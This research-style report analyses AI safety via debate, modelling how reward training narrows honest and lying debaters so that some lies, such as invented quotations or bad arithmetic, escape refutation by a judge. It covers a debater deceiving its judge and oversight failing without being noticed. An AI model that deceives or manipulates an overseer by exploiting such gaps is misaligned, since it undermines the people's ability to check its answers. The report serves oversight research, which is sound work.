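# Whether the honest or the lying debater's narrowing leaves lies unchallenged in AI safety via debate

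## What does it mean for a debater to narrow during training?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI models argue about an answer, a judge (a person or a weaker AI model) picks the winner, and the verdict is the reward in training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* because a person who sees only the answer may miss a subtle or technical flaw. A second model of equal ability, rewarded for winning, has an incentive to find the flaw and explain it.

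Debate works only while the opposing model can still give the right reply. Training by reward tends to narrow the range of things a model says. This narrowing can affect the honest debater, the lying debater, or both, and a lie can go unchallenged in any of these cases.

### The game and the hope behind it

In the simplest version of debate, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum.

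Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate stops once neither side expects another statement to change the judge's mind. The debate follows a single line through an enormous tree of possible arguments, which keeps it short enough for a person to judge.

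The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater that lies will lose to an opponent that looks for the flaw, and honesty becomes the best strategy. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim, but they support the wider idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A judge that can do only quick computations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE by watching two perfect debaters. PSPACE covers everything solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. If the same judge checks a single answer without an opponent to criticise it, it can settle only problems in the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller.

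Unlike a perfect debater, which finds a refutation whenever one exists, a trained debater finds only refutations it can still produce after training. The one experiment in the 2018 paper did not test this limit. Two programs argued over which digit a handwritten image showed, revealing one pixel per turn to a judge that saw nothing else. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% on six random pixels to 88.9% on six pixels chosen in debate. But both programs searched through thousands of possible continuations before every move and carried nothing over from earlier games, so they could not have narrowed during training.

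Language-model debaters carry habits from one debate to the next because, after each batch of debates, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model to make the statements that won more likely. They learn by self-play, debating copies or versions of themselves. This keeps the opponents evenly matched, and each improvement on one side gives the other a harder task. But apart from any examples the model saw beforehand, the honest side learns to refute lies only from the ones its own copy tells. Once training ends, the model can answer without a debate, so the safety of its answer depends on what it learned in training.

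### Who is honest and who is lying

In the 2018 proposal, neither debater has to lie. Each picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one. Most later training runs have set the debaters up to disagree, in one of two ways.

One way is to assign sides. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used multiple-choice questions about short stories. One copy of the model defended the correct answer, and another defended the wrong answer that human annotators had marked as the most tempting. Both copies could read the story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Each copy gave an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech in reply. Its reward was the judge's expected confidence in its side at the end. The copy defending the correct answer is therefore always the honest debater, and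 the other is always the lying debater.

The other way is to have a proposer and a critic. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a proposer called Alice solves a mathematics problem and a critic called Bob writes a short critique of her solution. A weaker judge model, which stays fixed during training, then votes eight times on whether her final answer is correct. Alice's reward r is the share of votes in her favour and Bob's is 1 − r, so six votes out of eight give her 0.75 and him 0.25. Bob therefore gets a higher reward when more votes go against Alice's answer, even if it is correct. He is the honest debater when her answer is wrong and the lying debater when it is right. Alice's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at about 75% in these runs, and at that level Bob is the lying debater in about three debates out of four.

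*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a looser format in which the critic may agree with the proposer. When the critic is right to agree, neither debater is lying.

"Honest" and "lying" describe positions in a debate, not a model's motives. A proposer that makes an innocent mistake in long division and defends the result is the lying debater. Often a single network plays both parts, but one side can still narrow without the other because a language model's output depends on its prompt. When told to defend one answer, the model can come to put most of its probability on a few arguments, while still spreading it over many arguments when told to defend the opposite answer. The two parts aren't fully separate, since both use the same weights, and Kenton and colleagues caution that learning one part may interfere with learning the other.

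### Policy entropy, and why rewarding winners lowers it

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which a model chooses what to do next. For a language model it is a set of probabilities over possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Policy entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are. For choices with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

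If a debater has two possible replies and uses each half of the time, the entropy is 0.69. It falls to 0.33 when the split is 90% to 10%, to 0.06 when it is 99% to 1%, and to zero when the debater always gives the same reply. For language models, researchers usually compute entropy at every token and average the results over many responses.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, worked out why the number tends to fall. Under the basic policy gradient method, one training step changes a choice's logit (the raw score from which its probability comes) by

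η × p × A

where η is the learning rate, p is the current probability of the choice, and A is its advantage, meaning how much more reward it earns than the model's average. Suppose a debater meets some lie with one of three replies. Reply X has probability 0.6 and reply Y has 0.3, and both always win. Reply Z has 0.1 and always loses. The average reward is 0.9, so X and Y each have an advantage of 0.1 and Z has −0.9. The step raises the score of X by 0.06η and the score of Y by 0.03η, and it cuts the score of Z by 0.09η. X and Y are equally good, yet X pulls away from Y, because the model tries X twice as often and so collects twice as much credit for it.

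A rare choice that wins has the opposite effect, because raising its probability evens out the distribution and increases entropy. But the model has to produce the rare choice first. Cui and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt. With eight samples, a reply with probability 0.1 is missed 43% of the time, and one with probability 0.01 is missed 92% of the time. A reply that isn't sampled gets no reward, however good it is, and loses probability to the winning replies that were sampled.

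Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families on mathematics and code for 2,400 steps, with no measure to protect entropy. They found that 73% of the total entropy loss came in the first 200 steps and 94% in the first 800. Most of the performance gain came in the same early period. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, reports that a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) finds the same tendency in many policy gradient algorithms.

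Entropy commonly falls during training, but a model can learn without this fall. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a bonus that switched on whenever entropy dropped below its starting level. Accuracy on a set of competition problems kept rising and ended higher than in the run without the bonus. They also found that lower entropy goes with less varied responses, which is the finding that matters for debate.

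It is uncertain how far these numbers apply to debaters. Cui, Jin and their colleagues rewarded their models using fixed, automatic checks of whether answers were correct, whereas a debater's reward depends on an opponent that is also learning. A favourite reply can stop winning once the opponent adapts to it, and the model may then start varying its replies again. The same mechanism should operate in debate training, but the 73% is not a forecast of its effect there.

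### Harmless and harmful narrowing

We can't tell from low entropy alone whether a debater has lost anything it needs. Suppose a council put speed cameras on a ring road at the start of 2024, and the debate is about whether they reduced crashes. The true answer is no. The road had 30, 29, 31 and 30 crashes from 2019 to 2022, then 48 in 2023, when roadworks narrowed the lanes, and 30 again in 2024. Traffic was 7.3 million vehicles in both 2022 and 2024. Both debaters can read the council's records, but the judge sees only what they quote. The lying debater, which has to argue that the cameras worked, has three arguments.

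| False argument | The flaw | A working refutation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes fell from 48 to 30 in the year the cameras went up. | The comparison uses an abnormal year. | Give the figures for 2019 to 2022, which show that 30 is normal. |
| The council's engineers wrote that the cameras "prevented a dozen collisions". | The quotation is invented. | Quote what the engineers did write, which was that they found no effect. |
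| Thirty crashes among 7.3 million vehicles is 2.1 per million, half the 2022 rate of 4.1. | The division is wrong. | Redo it: 30 divided by 7.3 is 4.1, the same as in 2022. |

Each row stands for a lie family, a group of false arguments that share a flaw and can be refuted in the same way. Comparing one quiet month with one busy month belongs in the first row, and inventing a statement by the police belongs in the second. A refutation counts as working only if the judge can see the flaw once the debater points it out, so a correct reply that leaves the judge confused doesn't count.

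A debater's repertoire is the set of arguments it still makes often enough for them to appear in training. The debater narrows when it loses arguments from that set. Which arguments are in the set depends on the number of debates sampled as well as on the model, because an argument made once in ten thousand debates will appear in a long training run but probably not in a short one.

Suppose the honest debater begins with two good replies to the first lie, listing the crashes of earlier years or pointing to the roadworks. After training, it only lists the crashes. Its entropy has dropped and its repertoire is smaller, but it still exposes every lie in that family, so the loss is harmless. If it instead stops redoing sums, it misses every false argument that hides a bad calculation.

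An honest debater's replies can have the same entropy whether it exposes every lie or only some of them. One honest debater might always list crash counts from earlier years against the first lie, quote the engineers against the second and redo the division against the third. Its reply to any given lie never varies, so the entropy of its replies to each lie is zero, and it exposes all three. Another might answer every lie by listing the earlier crash counts. Its entropy is also zero, but two of the three lies succeed, because the judge can't tell from crash counts that a quotation is fake or that a rate per vehicle is wrong. If the second debater had ten equally likely wordings of its one reply, its entropy would rise to 2.3 nats, but the same two lies would still succeed.

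Researchers who train models on mathematics and code have found the same gap between variety of wording and variety of ideas. According to *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), a model can stay uncertain from token to token while its final solutions collapse to a narrow set. *DyJR* (2026) and *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) both note that token-level measures do not distinguish a new approach from a rewording of an old one. For this reason, *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports a second entropy alongside the usual one, computed from how often each distinct final answer appears among 32 attempts. The existing measure closest to a debater's repertoire is probably the "strategy retention" of *EliteReplay* (2026). For questions on which the original model found at least two different correct strategies, it measures the share of those strategies that the model can still reach after training.

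Losing diversity probably does more harm in debate than in mathematics. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes diversity collapse as convergence on a few solutions to a problem while other valid ones are lost. One valid solution is enough for a single mathematics problem, but an honest debater doesn't choose which lie it will face, so it needs at least one working refutation for every family of lies.

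### Unmet and unrefuted lies

The lying debater has a repertoire too. Suppose its invented quotations win more often than its misleading comparison and its bad division. Training then shifts it towards invented quotations, and it stops using the other two. Those two become unmet lies, which are lies that the honest debater never practises against because the lying debater doesn't tell them during training. The honest debater gets a lot of practice at checking quotations but none at checking sums. If the lying debater had only stopped inventing quotations from the police and kept inventing them from engineers, the honest debater would have lost very little, since the same kind of reply works against both.

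A lie goes unrefuted when the lying debater tells it in training and the honest debater has no working refutation. For example, an honest debater that answers everything with the crash figures of earlier years fails to refute the invented quotation, so the judge sides with the lying debater. Training then rewards the lie and makes it more common. This can also happen without narrowing, if the honest debater never knew a working refutation.

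Both kinds can end as an unchallenged lie, which is one that faces no working refutation when a debater tells it, whether in training or after the model is in use. An unrefuted lie is already unchallenged during training. An unmet lie becomes unchallenged only if it comes up later and the honest debater fails to answer it. The honest debater may well succeed, either with a refutation it learned before the lie disappeared or with one it works out on the spot from skills it learned elsewhere. A lie can also move from one group to the other. Suppose the bad division drops out at step 200 and the honest debater, with no sums to check, gradually stops checking them (Irving and colleagues worried about this sort of forgetting in 2018). If the lying debater tries the bad division again at step 900, it wins, and the lie is unrefuted from then on.

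## When does training teach a debater to refute a lie?

An honest debater learns to refute a lie from debates in which the lying debater tells the lie, the honest debater gives a working refutation, and the judge rewards it. If any of these is rare, learning is slow. We can use a simple mathematical model to work out how slow, and to compare the effect of a rare lie with that of a rare refutation. The model is this report's own illustration, but the mathematics is standard. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) uses very similar equations to explain why reinforcement learning sometimes stalls.

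### The model

Suppose the lying debater tells one lie per debate, and the lie comes from family i with probability pᵢ. The honest debater gives one reply, which is a working refutation with probability sᵢ. If the reply doesn't work, the judge still rules for the honest debater with probability b. If it does work, that chance rises by D, to b + D. The honest debater's share of wins is then

W = b + D × (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …)

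D is small when the judge often gets the verdict wrong even after a debater has pointed out the flaw. Kenton and colleagues may have run into this problem. In a side experiment, they trained only the critic, on a fixed set of solutions, with a reward based on the correct verdicts. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict. They suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or its feedback was noisy.

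### How fast the honest debater learns

Let each sᵢ depend on one adjustable number, θᵢ, through the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability:

sᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−θᵢ))

Giving each family its own θ means that practice against one family has no effect on the others. This assumption is unrealistic, and a later part of this section relaxes it.

The policy gradient is the rate at which W rises as θᵢ rises. Since the slope of the logistic function is sᵢ(1 − sᵢ), the gradient is

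pᵢ × D × sᵢ × (1 − sᵢ)

This is the rule from the previous section (the probability of a choice times its advantage) multiplied by how often the lie comes up. A working refutation earns b + D on average, and the debater's replies to this lie earn b + D × sᵢ on average, so the advantage of a working refutation is the difference, D × (1 − sᵢ).

Each debate moves θᵢ by the learning rate η times this gradient. The effect on sᵢ picks up the slope of the logistic function a second time, so sᵢ grows per debate by

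η × pᵢ × D × sᵢ² × (1 − sᵢ)²

When sᵢ is small, the speed of learning is proportional to its square. A debater that refutes a lie 2% of the time improves four times as fast as one that refutes it 1% of the time. Adding up the time needed to climb from a small starting value s₀ to a large one gives roughly

1 / (η × pᵢ × D × s₀) debates

If the lying debater tells the lie half as often, the honest debater takes twice as long to learn to refute it. Learning also takes about twice as long if the honest debater starts out half as likely to refute the lie.

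Supervised learning suffers less from this problem. If someone supplies the right reply whenever the lie comes up, the factor sᵢ drops out of the gradient, and the time to learn grows only with the logarithm of 1/s₀. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a gap of this kind between supervised and reinforcement learning for a simplified linear model. In that model, the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as one over the variance of the reward. For a win-or-lose reward with rare wins, the variance is roughly proportional to the chance of winning, so this bound also scales roughly as 1/s₀.

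Bad luck in sampling explains only part of the slowness. Razin and colleagues also trained small classifiers to favour certain labels and then rewarded a label that the first stage had left out. There were few enough labels to compute the exact gradient, so no sampling was involved. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised learning did so quickly. Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update, did not help, because it rescales the batch as a whole and examples with tiny gradients still contribute almost nothing compared with the rest.

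The model also predicts a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise. If s₀ is 0.00005, more than 99% of the time s takes to reach 0.5 passes before it reaches 0.01. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a similar curve for a model learning to write programs. The share of its programs that passed every test stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps and then rose abruptly.

### Ten thousand debates

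Suppose that, for the bad division in the ring-road debate, a working refutation always wins and any other reply loses, so b = 0 and D = 1. The training run has 10,000 debates. The last row of the table uses a learning rate of 0.025 per debate, chosen so that the honest debater learns within the run if neither side has narrowed.

| | Neither side narrowed | Lying debater narrowed | Honest debater narrowed |
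| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of the lie (p) | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.10 |
| Chance of a working refutation (s) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Expected encounters with the lie | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Expected working refutations | 50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance of at least one | nearly 100% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Expected debates lost to the lie | 950 | about 1 | about 1,000 |
| Debates needed to reach s = 0.5 | 9,900 | 9.9 million | 8.0 million |

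These counts assume that p and s stay at their starting values. In both narrowed cases, their product is 5 in a million, which is the chance that a debate contains both the lie and a working refutation. The chance of at least one such debate in 10,000 depends only on that product, so it is 4.9% in both cases.

Narrowing by either debater therefore blocks learning about equally, but the transcripts differ. If the honest debater has narrowed, about 1,000 transcripts show the same bad division winning, whereas if the lying debater has narrowed, about one does, and there is a 37% chance that the lie never appears. The harm each kind of narrowing does after training depends on how often someone tells the lie then.

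The chance of learning is probably below even 4.9%, because one success is rarely enough. The best evidence comes from *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles in which, for example, a key usually opens a locked chest. Sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works, so after a couple of failures the model should switch tools. The researchers wrote the training games, so they could control how often a new model would try switching.

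They then applied GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of attempts at each problem and scores each attempt against the group's average. The expected number of groups with at least one attempt that switched and won predicted whether a run would learn to switch. With about 10 such groups, one run in ten learned to switch. With 35, half did, and with 80, nine in ten did. These thresholds come from that puzzle world and will differ for debate, but an expected count of 0.05 is far below them.

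Their results also support the model's prediction that rarity matters only relative to the length of training. When the switch appeared in at most one in 232 decisions in the training games, none of 90 runs learned it. When the researchers gave the one-in-232 case four and eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs succeeded, close to the 15.1 predicted from their count. In the ring-road example, it would take 10 million debates to bring the expected number of working refutations back to 50.

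### What the lying debater learns

So far p has been fixed, but the lying debater is also learning. A lie from family i wins with probability 1 − b − D × sᵢ. Suppose the lying debater has a raw score for each family and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, as language models do. The gradient for the score of family i is then

pᵢ × D × (average s − sᵢ)

where the average is taken over all the lies it currently tells. The score rises if the honest debater refutes this family less often than average, and falls if it refutes it more often. Here is an example with D = 1 and an average s of 0.35.

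| Lie family | Share of lies (p) | Chance of a working refutation (s) | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented quotation | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.090 |
| Misleading comparison | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.045 |
| Wrong division | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.045 |

The lying debater moves towards invented quotations, which the honest debater is worst at refuting. The designers of debate want this, since it gives the honest debater practice where it is weak. But the misleading comparison also becomes rarer, even though the honest debater still fails to refute it half the time. A lie survives in training only if it does at least as well as the other lies. One that wins 95% of the time can still fade to p = 0.0001 if the others win every time, though slowly because the difference is small. A lie's disappearance therefore doesn't show that the honest debater learned to refute it.

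The gradient has no term that moves the lying debater back towards lies the honest debater already refutes well. If the honest debater refutes every family of lies equally often, the gradient is zero for all of them, and which lies stay common is random. In Irving and colleagues' original format, neither debater has to lie, so lies may disappear altogether, and the honest side would then get no practice at refuting them.

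The lying debater should return to an abandoned lie if the honest debater forgets how to answer it. In the model it does, but slowly, because the gradient is scaled by pᵢ, the probability of choosing that lie. Suppose the probability of the bad division has fallen to 0.0001 and it now wins every time, while the honest debater refutes 90% of the other lies. At the same learning rate of 0.025, the lie needs a few hundred thousand debates to become common again, so a run of 10,000 debates would end long before that.

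### Practice that carries over

Assuming that each family has its own θ probably makes the rare-lie case look worse than it is, because a debater that checks one suspicious figure may get better at checking others.

Suppose each debate about another family is worth 1% of a debate about this one. The effective exposure to family i becomes

pᵢ + 0.01 × (1 − pᵢ)

When the lying debater has narrowed, even weak carry-over raises exposure to the rare lie about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0101. The 10,000 debates now contain the equivalent of 101 encounters and five working refutations, and the number of debates needed to reach s = 0.5 falls from 9.9 million to about 98,000.

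It does little for the narrowed honest debater, whose exposure rises only from 0.10 to 0.109. That debater already meets the lie often, and what it lacks is a reply that works. It would benefit if successful refutations of other lies raised its chance of refuting this one directly. In the model, this adds a term to the gradient for every other family j:

0.01 × pⱼ × D × sⱼ × (1 − sⱼ)

If sⱼ is 0.5 for all the other families, these terms add up to 450 times the narrowed debater's own gradient. They help less as the debater masters the other families, because (1 − sⱼ) goes to zero.

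In the puzzle experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, carry-over between rules was nearly complete. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch tools on none of the nine test rules, 53 on all nine, and only 19 on some but not all. In one run the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. But the nine rules all have the same structure, so a single skill covers them. Redoing a division and looking up a quotation have much less in common, so carry-over between them may be weaker.

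Results on more varied problems are less encouraging. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) did a small training run with an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems, and found that reward raised the solve rate on a problem only after the model had sampled a success on it. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) reports that for seven physical mechanisms, none of the roughly 8,500 answers sampled per mechanism earned a reward, which left their policy gradient at zero. *DRIVE* (2025) describes a model trained on four programming problems. Its accuracy rose to about 80% on two of them and stayed at 12.5% on another. On the remaining problem, accuracy rose from 12% to 36.7%, which the paper attributes partly to practice on the others.

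Practice against one lie can also make a debater worse at refuting another. Schaul and colleagues analysed a learner with two situations and two actions, where each action is right in one situation. Some of the learner's parameters are specific to one situation, but one shared parameter favours the same action in both. We can read the situations as two lies and the actions as two replies, each refuting one lie. If the debater refutes the first lie 5% of the time and the second 50% of the time, then under their equations, the 5% falls, because practice against the second lie also makes the debater more likely to use that reply against the first, where it doesn't work. The debater starts to improve against the first lie only once it has largely mastered the second. With eight situations, the learner typically picked up a few together and then the rest one at a time, with each wait much longer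 than the last.

Something similar seems to have happened in the puzzle experiments when the switch was very rare. The key kept working on ordinary chests, so training kept rewarding it, and the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer fell by between a quarter and a half. An honest debater whose usual reply beats most lies could lose its rarer replies in the same way.

So carry-over is probably strong within a skill such as checking arithmetic and weak or even harmful between unrelated skills. The 1% figure is only an illustration, and no fixed number would suit every pair of families.

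### What else the model omits

The model sorts replies into those that work and those that don't, but a real debater chooses among many replies, some of which win occasionally. A mediocre reply can slow the learning of a better one. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions. When the best action starts with a probability of 5% and the second-best with 1%, the learner is close to optimal after 100 iterations. When those probabilities are swapped, it first moves towards the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 iterations to get away from it. An honest debater could likewise settle on a vague reply that sometimes persuades the judge.

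Partial credit would speed up learning. A clumsy refutation may win two of a judge's eight votes, which gives the debater a reward to learn from even when it never wins outright. *RL Grokking Recipe* found that training failed when it rewarded only programs that passed every test, but the model began to improve when training started with a reward for each test passed.

The update rule matters too. The model uses the plain policy gradient, while many training runs use GRPO, which usually divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves, under mild assumptions, that GRPO raises the probability of success above the starting model's. In a group of eight replies with one winner, the division roughly triples the size of the update. But a group without a winner still contributes nothing, so the division can't help the debater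 learn refutations it never samples. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues added the division to their recipe, runs needed about one and a half times as many successful groups as without it.

In the model, each debate has one lie and one reply, but most real formats allow longer arguments and some allow a rebuttal. A lying debater that can respond may persuade the judge to reject a good refutation, which lowers D. An honest debater with a second turn may find the flaw it missed in the first, which raises s.

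## What goes wrong when the lying debater narrows?

Once the honest debater beats every lie it meets, the lying debater earns the same reward whichever lie it tells, so the reward does nothing to keep rare lies in use. The honest debater gets no practice against the lies that stop being told, and its win rate stays high.

### How losing lies drop out

Suppose the honest debater in the ring-road debate now refutes the invented quotation, the misleading comparison and the wrong division every time. The gradient that used to steer the lying debater towards poorly refuted lies is zero, because the honest debater refutes them all equally well. GRPO also gives the lying debater no training signal from a group of eight speeches that all lose. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the usual diagnostics miss this, since loss curves and accuracy look stable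 while the updates do nothing. The honest debater also learns nothing from a group of eight successful refutations.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, give an equation for the balance between any two options i and j that a model can choose. Up to the learning rate, it is

rate of change of ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ × Aᵢ − pⱼ × Aⱼ

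where p is an option's probability and A is its advantage. The paper is about options that earn a reward. When two of those have the same positive advantage, the more common one pulls ahead. Lies that all lose have an advantage of zero, so they don't get this push, but nothing pushes them back towards balance either. If a lie fell to 1 in 10,000 earlier in training, while other lies were winning more, it stays at about 1 in 10,000 after they all start losing.

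Chance can still change the mix of lies, because judges make mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly sides with a lie in 5% of debates, at random, and the lying debater has two lies that it tells equally often. Each win makes the winning lie a little more likely. With the learning rate of 0.025 from the previous section, 10,000 debates typically turn the 50–50 split into about 63–37. If GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in groups of eight, the split ends up closer to 80–20, because the division magnifies the effect of a lone win in a group. The drift slows as one lie becomes rare, because the model seldom samples it. For the same reason, a lopsided mix takes a long time to recover.

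At this rate, chance alone would not remove a common lie within the run. Most of the loss probably happens earlier, while some lies still win more often than others. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* describes a faster collapse in a small simulation, where GRPO started from an even split among correct answers and converged on an arbitrary one. But those answers earned reward, so the result doesn't apply directly to lies that lose.

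Many training algorithms also have a bias that turns random rewards into steady narrowing. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) trace it to clipping, a rule that limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability, in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. A common setting stops rewarding an increase once the probability has grown by 20%. This limit never affects a token with probability 0.9, which can grow by only 11% before reaching 1, but it stops a token with probability 0.01 at 0.012. Rare tokens therefore gain less from lucky rewards than they would without the limit. A matching limit on decreases protects rare tokens, but its effect was weaker in the experiments.

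Park and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on random rewards, and entropy fell in all three families. Entropy stayed roughly constant in an untrained network, whose choices start out almost uniform, but language models' choices are far from uniform. In a 3-billion-parameter model learning school mathematics from real rewards, the share of positions where one token had at least 90% of the probability was 78% before training and rose to 92% after 360 steps. A judge's random errors could therefore narrow both debaters even when neither has anything left to learn. The random-reward experiments measured entropy over tokens, however, so we can't infer from them how quickly whole families of lies would disappear.

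There is a counterweight. Many training runs include a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from a reference model, usually the one it started as. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with such a penalty, the best policy gives every option a probability proportional to

p₀ × e^(V/τ)

where p₀ is the option's probability in the reference model, V is its expected reward and τ is the strength of the penalty. No option that the reference model could choose ever reaches zero. If all lies lose, V is the same for all of them, and the best mix of lies is exactly the one the model started with.

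This protection is limited because a small difference in how often two lies win has a large effect on how often the debater tells them. With τ = 0.01, a lie that wins 5 percentage points less often than another becomes about 150 times rarer relative to it. If the difference later disappears, the penalty pulls the rare lie back up, but under the plain policy gradient that pull is proportional to the lie's current probability, so recovery can take longer than the training run. A stronger penalty may interfere with learning. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports that the strongest penalty tested kept almost all of a small model's original variety on one task, and the model still solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. On another task, that figure was only 20.7% with the same penalty, compared with 81.6% with a rival method.

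### What happens to the honest debater

When the lying debater stops using the wrong division, the honest debater stops learning to refute it. In the simple model of the previous section, where each lie family has its own parameter, the honest debater would keep the skill it had. In a real network all the families share weights, so training on other lies can weaken that skill, much as the puzzle models became less likely to try the hammer while the key kept working.

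The honest debater's win rate doesn't show the damage, because it weights each kind of lie by how often the lying debater tells it. Suppose the honest debater still refutes 99% of invented quotations and misleading comparisons, but its success against wrong divisions has fallen from 99% to 40%. If wrong divisions make up 1 in 10,000 lies, it still wins 99.0% of its debates. If the three kinds of lie were equally common, it would win 79.3%.

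In 2018, Irving and colleagues described this danger as a possible cycle. Both agents learn to be honest and to point out flaws, then forget how to point out lies because there are none left, until one agent goes back to lying and wins for a while. They knew of no theory that ruled this out, but noted that a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents it. Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles in their mathematics debates. Because a steady win rate in self-play can hide changes in both players, they also had each player face opponents saved slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Both players improved at first and then levelled off by about 40% of the way through, with no clear cycling. But the opponents were only 5% of the run apart, so the test could have missed a slow cycle, or a lie that never came back during the run.

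If the lie returns while the honest debater can still sometimes refute it, the honest debater loses some debates, gets practice and recovers. But if its chance of refuting the lie has fallen very low, recovery may take longer than the rest of training, and the judge rewards the lie in the meantime.

### Does it matter if nobody tells the lie?

A natural objection is that an untold lie does no harm. If a model that answers without a debate has stopped telling a lie, people who use its answers don't hear that lie, so it doesn't matter whether the model could still refute it.

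Game theory also supports the objection. At a Nash equilibrium, neither debater can gain by changing its strategy alone. If the honest debater had no answer to some lie, the lying debater could gain by telling it, so the pair would not be at an equilibrium. At an exact equilibrium, therefore, the lying debater could not gain by switching to any lie, including those it never tells.

But training can stabilize without reaching an equilibrium. A lying debater shifts to a better lie only if it samples that lie often enough to learn that it wins. By the previous section's calculation, a lie with a probability of 1 in 10,000 could win every time and still take a few hundred thousand debates to become common again. Until then, the debaters look stable because the lying side hasn't found its best response.

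For the lie to do harm after training, someone has to tell it again, the honest debater has to fail to refute it, and someone has to rely on the verdict. If a lie comes up in a fraction r of N debates, and the honest debater refutes it with probability s, the expected number of unchallenged lies is

N × r × (1 − s)

Suppose people rely on 100,000 debates and wrong divisions come up in 2% of them. An honest debater that refutes 99% of the wrong divisions misses 20, while one that refutes 40% misses 1,200. If wrong divisions come up in only 1 debate in 10,000, the debater that refutes 40% misses 6.

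There are several ways for r to rise after training.

- **New questions.** A lie may have dropped out because something else worked better on the training questions. If those questions came with reports full of quotable experts, the lying debater could have settled on invented quotations. On a question about a table of figures with no experts to misquote, it may fall back on bad arithmetic.
- **Later training.** Developers often continue to train a model on other tasks. This changes the weights that both roles share, and it can make an old lie more common without restoring the reply to it.
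- **Another model.** A developer may use the honest debater to check answers from a newer or stronger system. That system went through different training, so its lies needn't be the ones that survived in the debates.
- **A different prompt.** The probabilities of lies depend on the instructions a model receives. A model that never makes up figures under the training prompt might do so when a user asks it to defend a conclusion at any cost.

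The objection is strongest for a model that answers without a debate, on questions like those it trained on, with no further training. In that case r stays about as low as it was at the end of training, so forgetting a refutation does little harm. The objection also holds when the lying debater has dropped only some members of a family, because practice against the rest preserves the refutation, and when the honest debater can work out a reply from skills it uses elsewhere.

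It is much weaker when people go on using debate as a check, since they need the check most when a model starts behaving differently. Irving and colleagues made a related point about an AI that tries to manipulate its judge. They argued that we are safer if the agents stay honest throughout training, and also safer if debate can correct a sudden large defection. If only the first is true, they argued, the system is probably not stable when disturbed. They had no measurements of how often a lie comes back after training.

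### Assigned sides and free choice

How rare lying can become depends on who chooses the positions. When the format assigns one debater the wrong answer, as in the short-story debates of Arnesen and colleagues, that debater has to argue for a false position in every debate. Narrowing can then change which lies the honest debater faces, but not how many. Even if the lying debater only ever invents quotations, the honest debater still faces 10,000 lies in 10,000 debates.

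A debater that is free to choose its answer can stop lying almost entirely. Suppose telling the truth earns 0.5 against an opponent that also tells the truth, and a lie always loses. Lying then has a negative advantage, so training makes it less frequent. If the debater starts by lying half the time and trains with the plain policy gradient at the same learning rate of 0.025, its share of lies falls to about 0.4% after 10,000 debates. It tells about 30 lies in the second half of the run, while a debater assigned to lie would tell 5,000.

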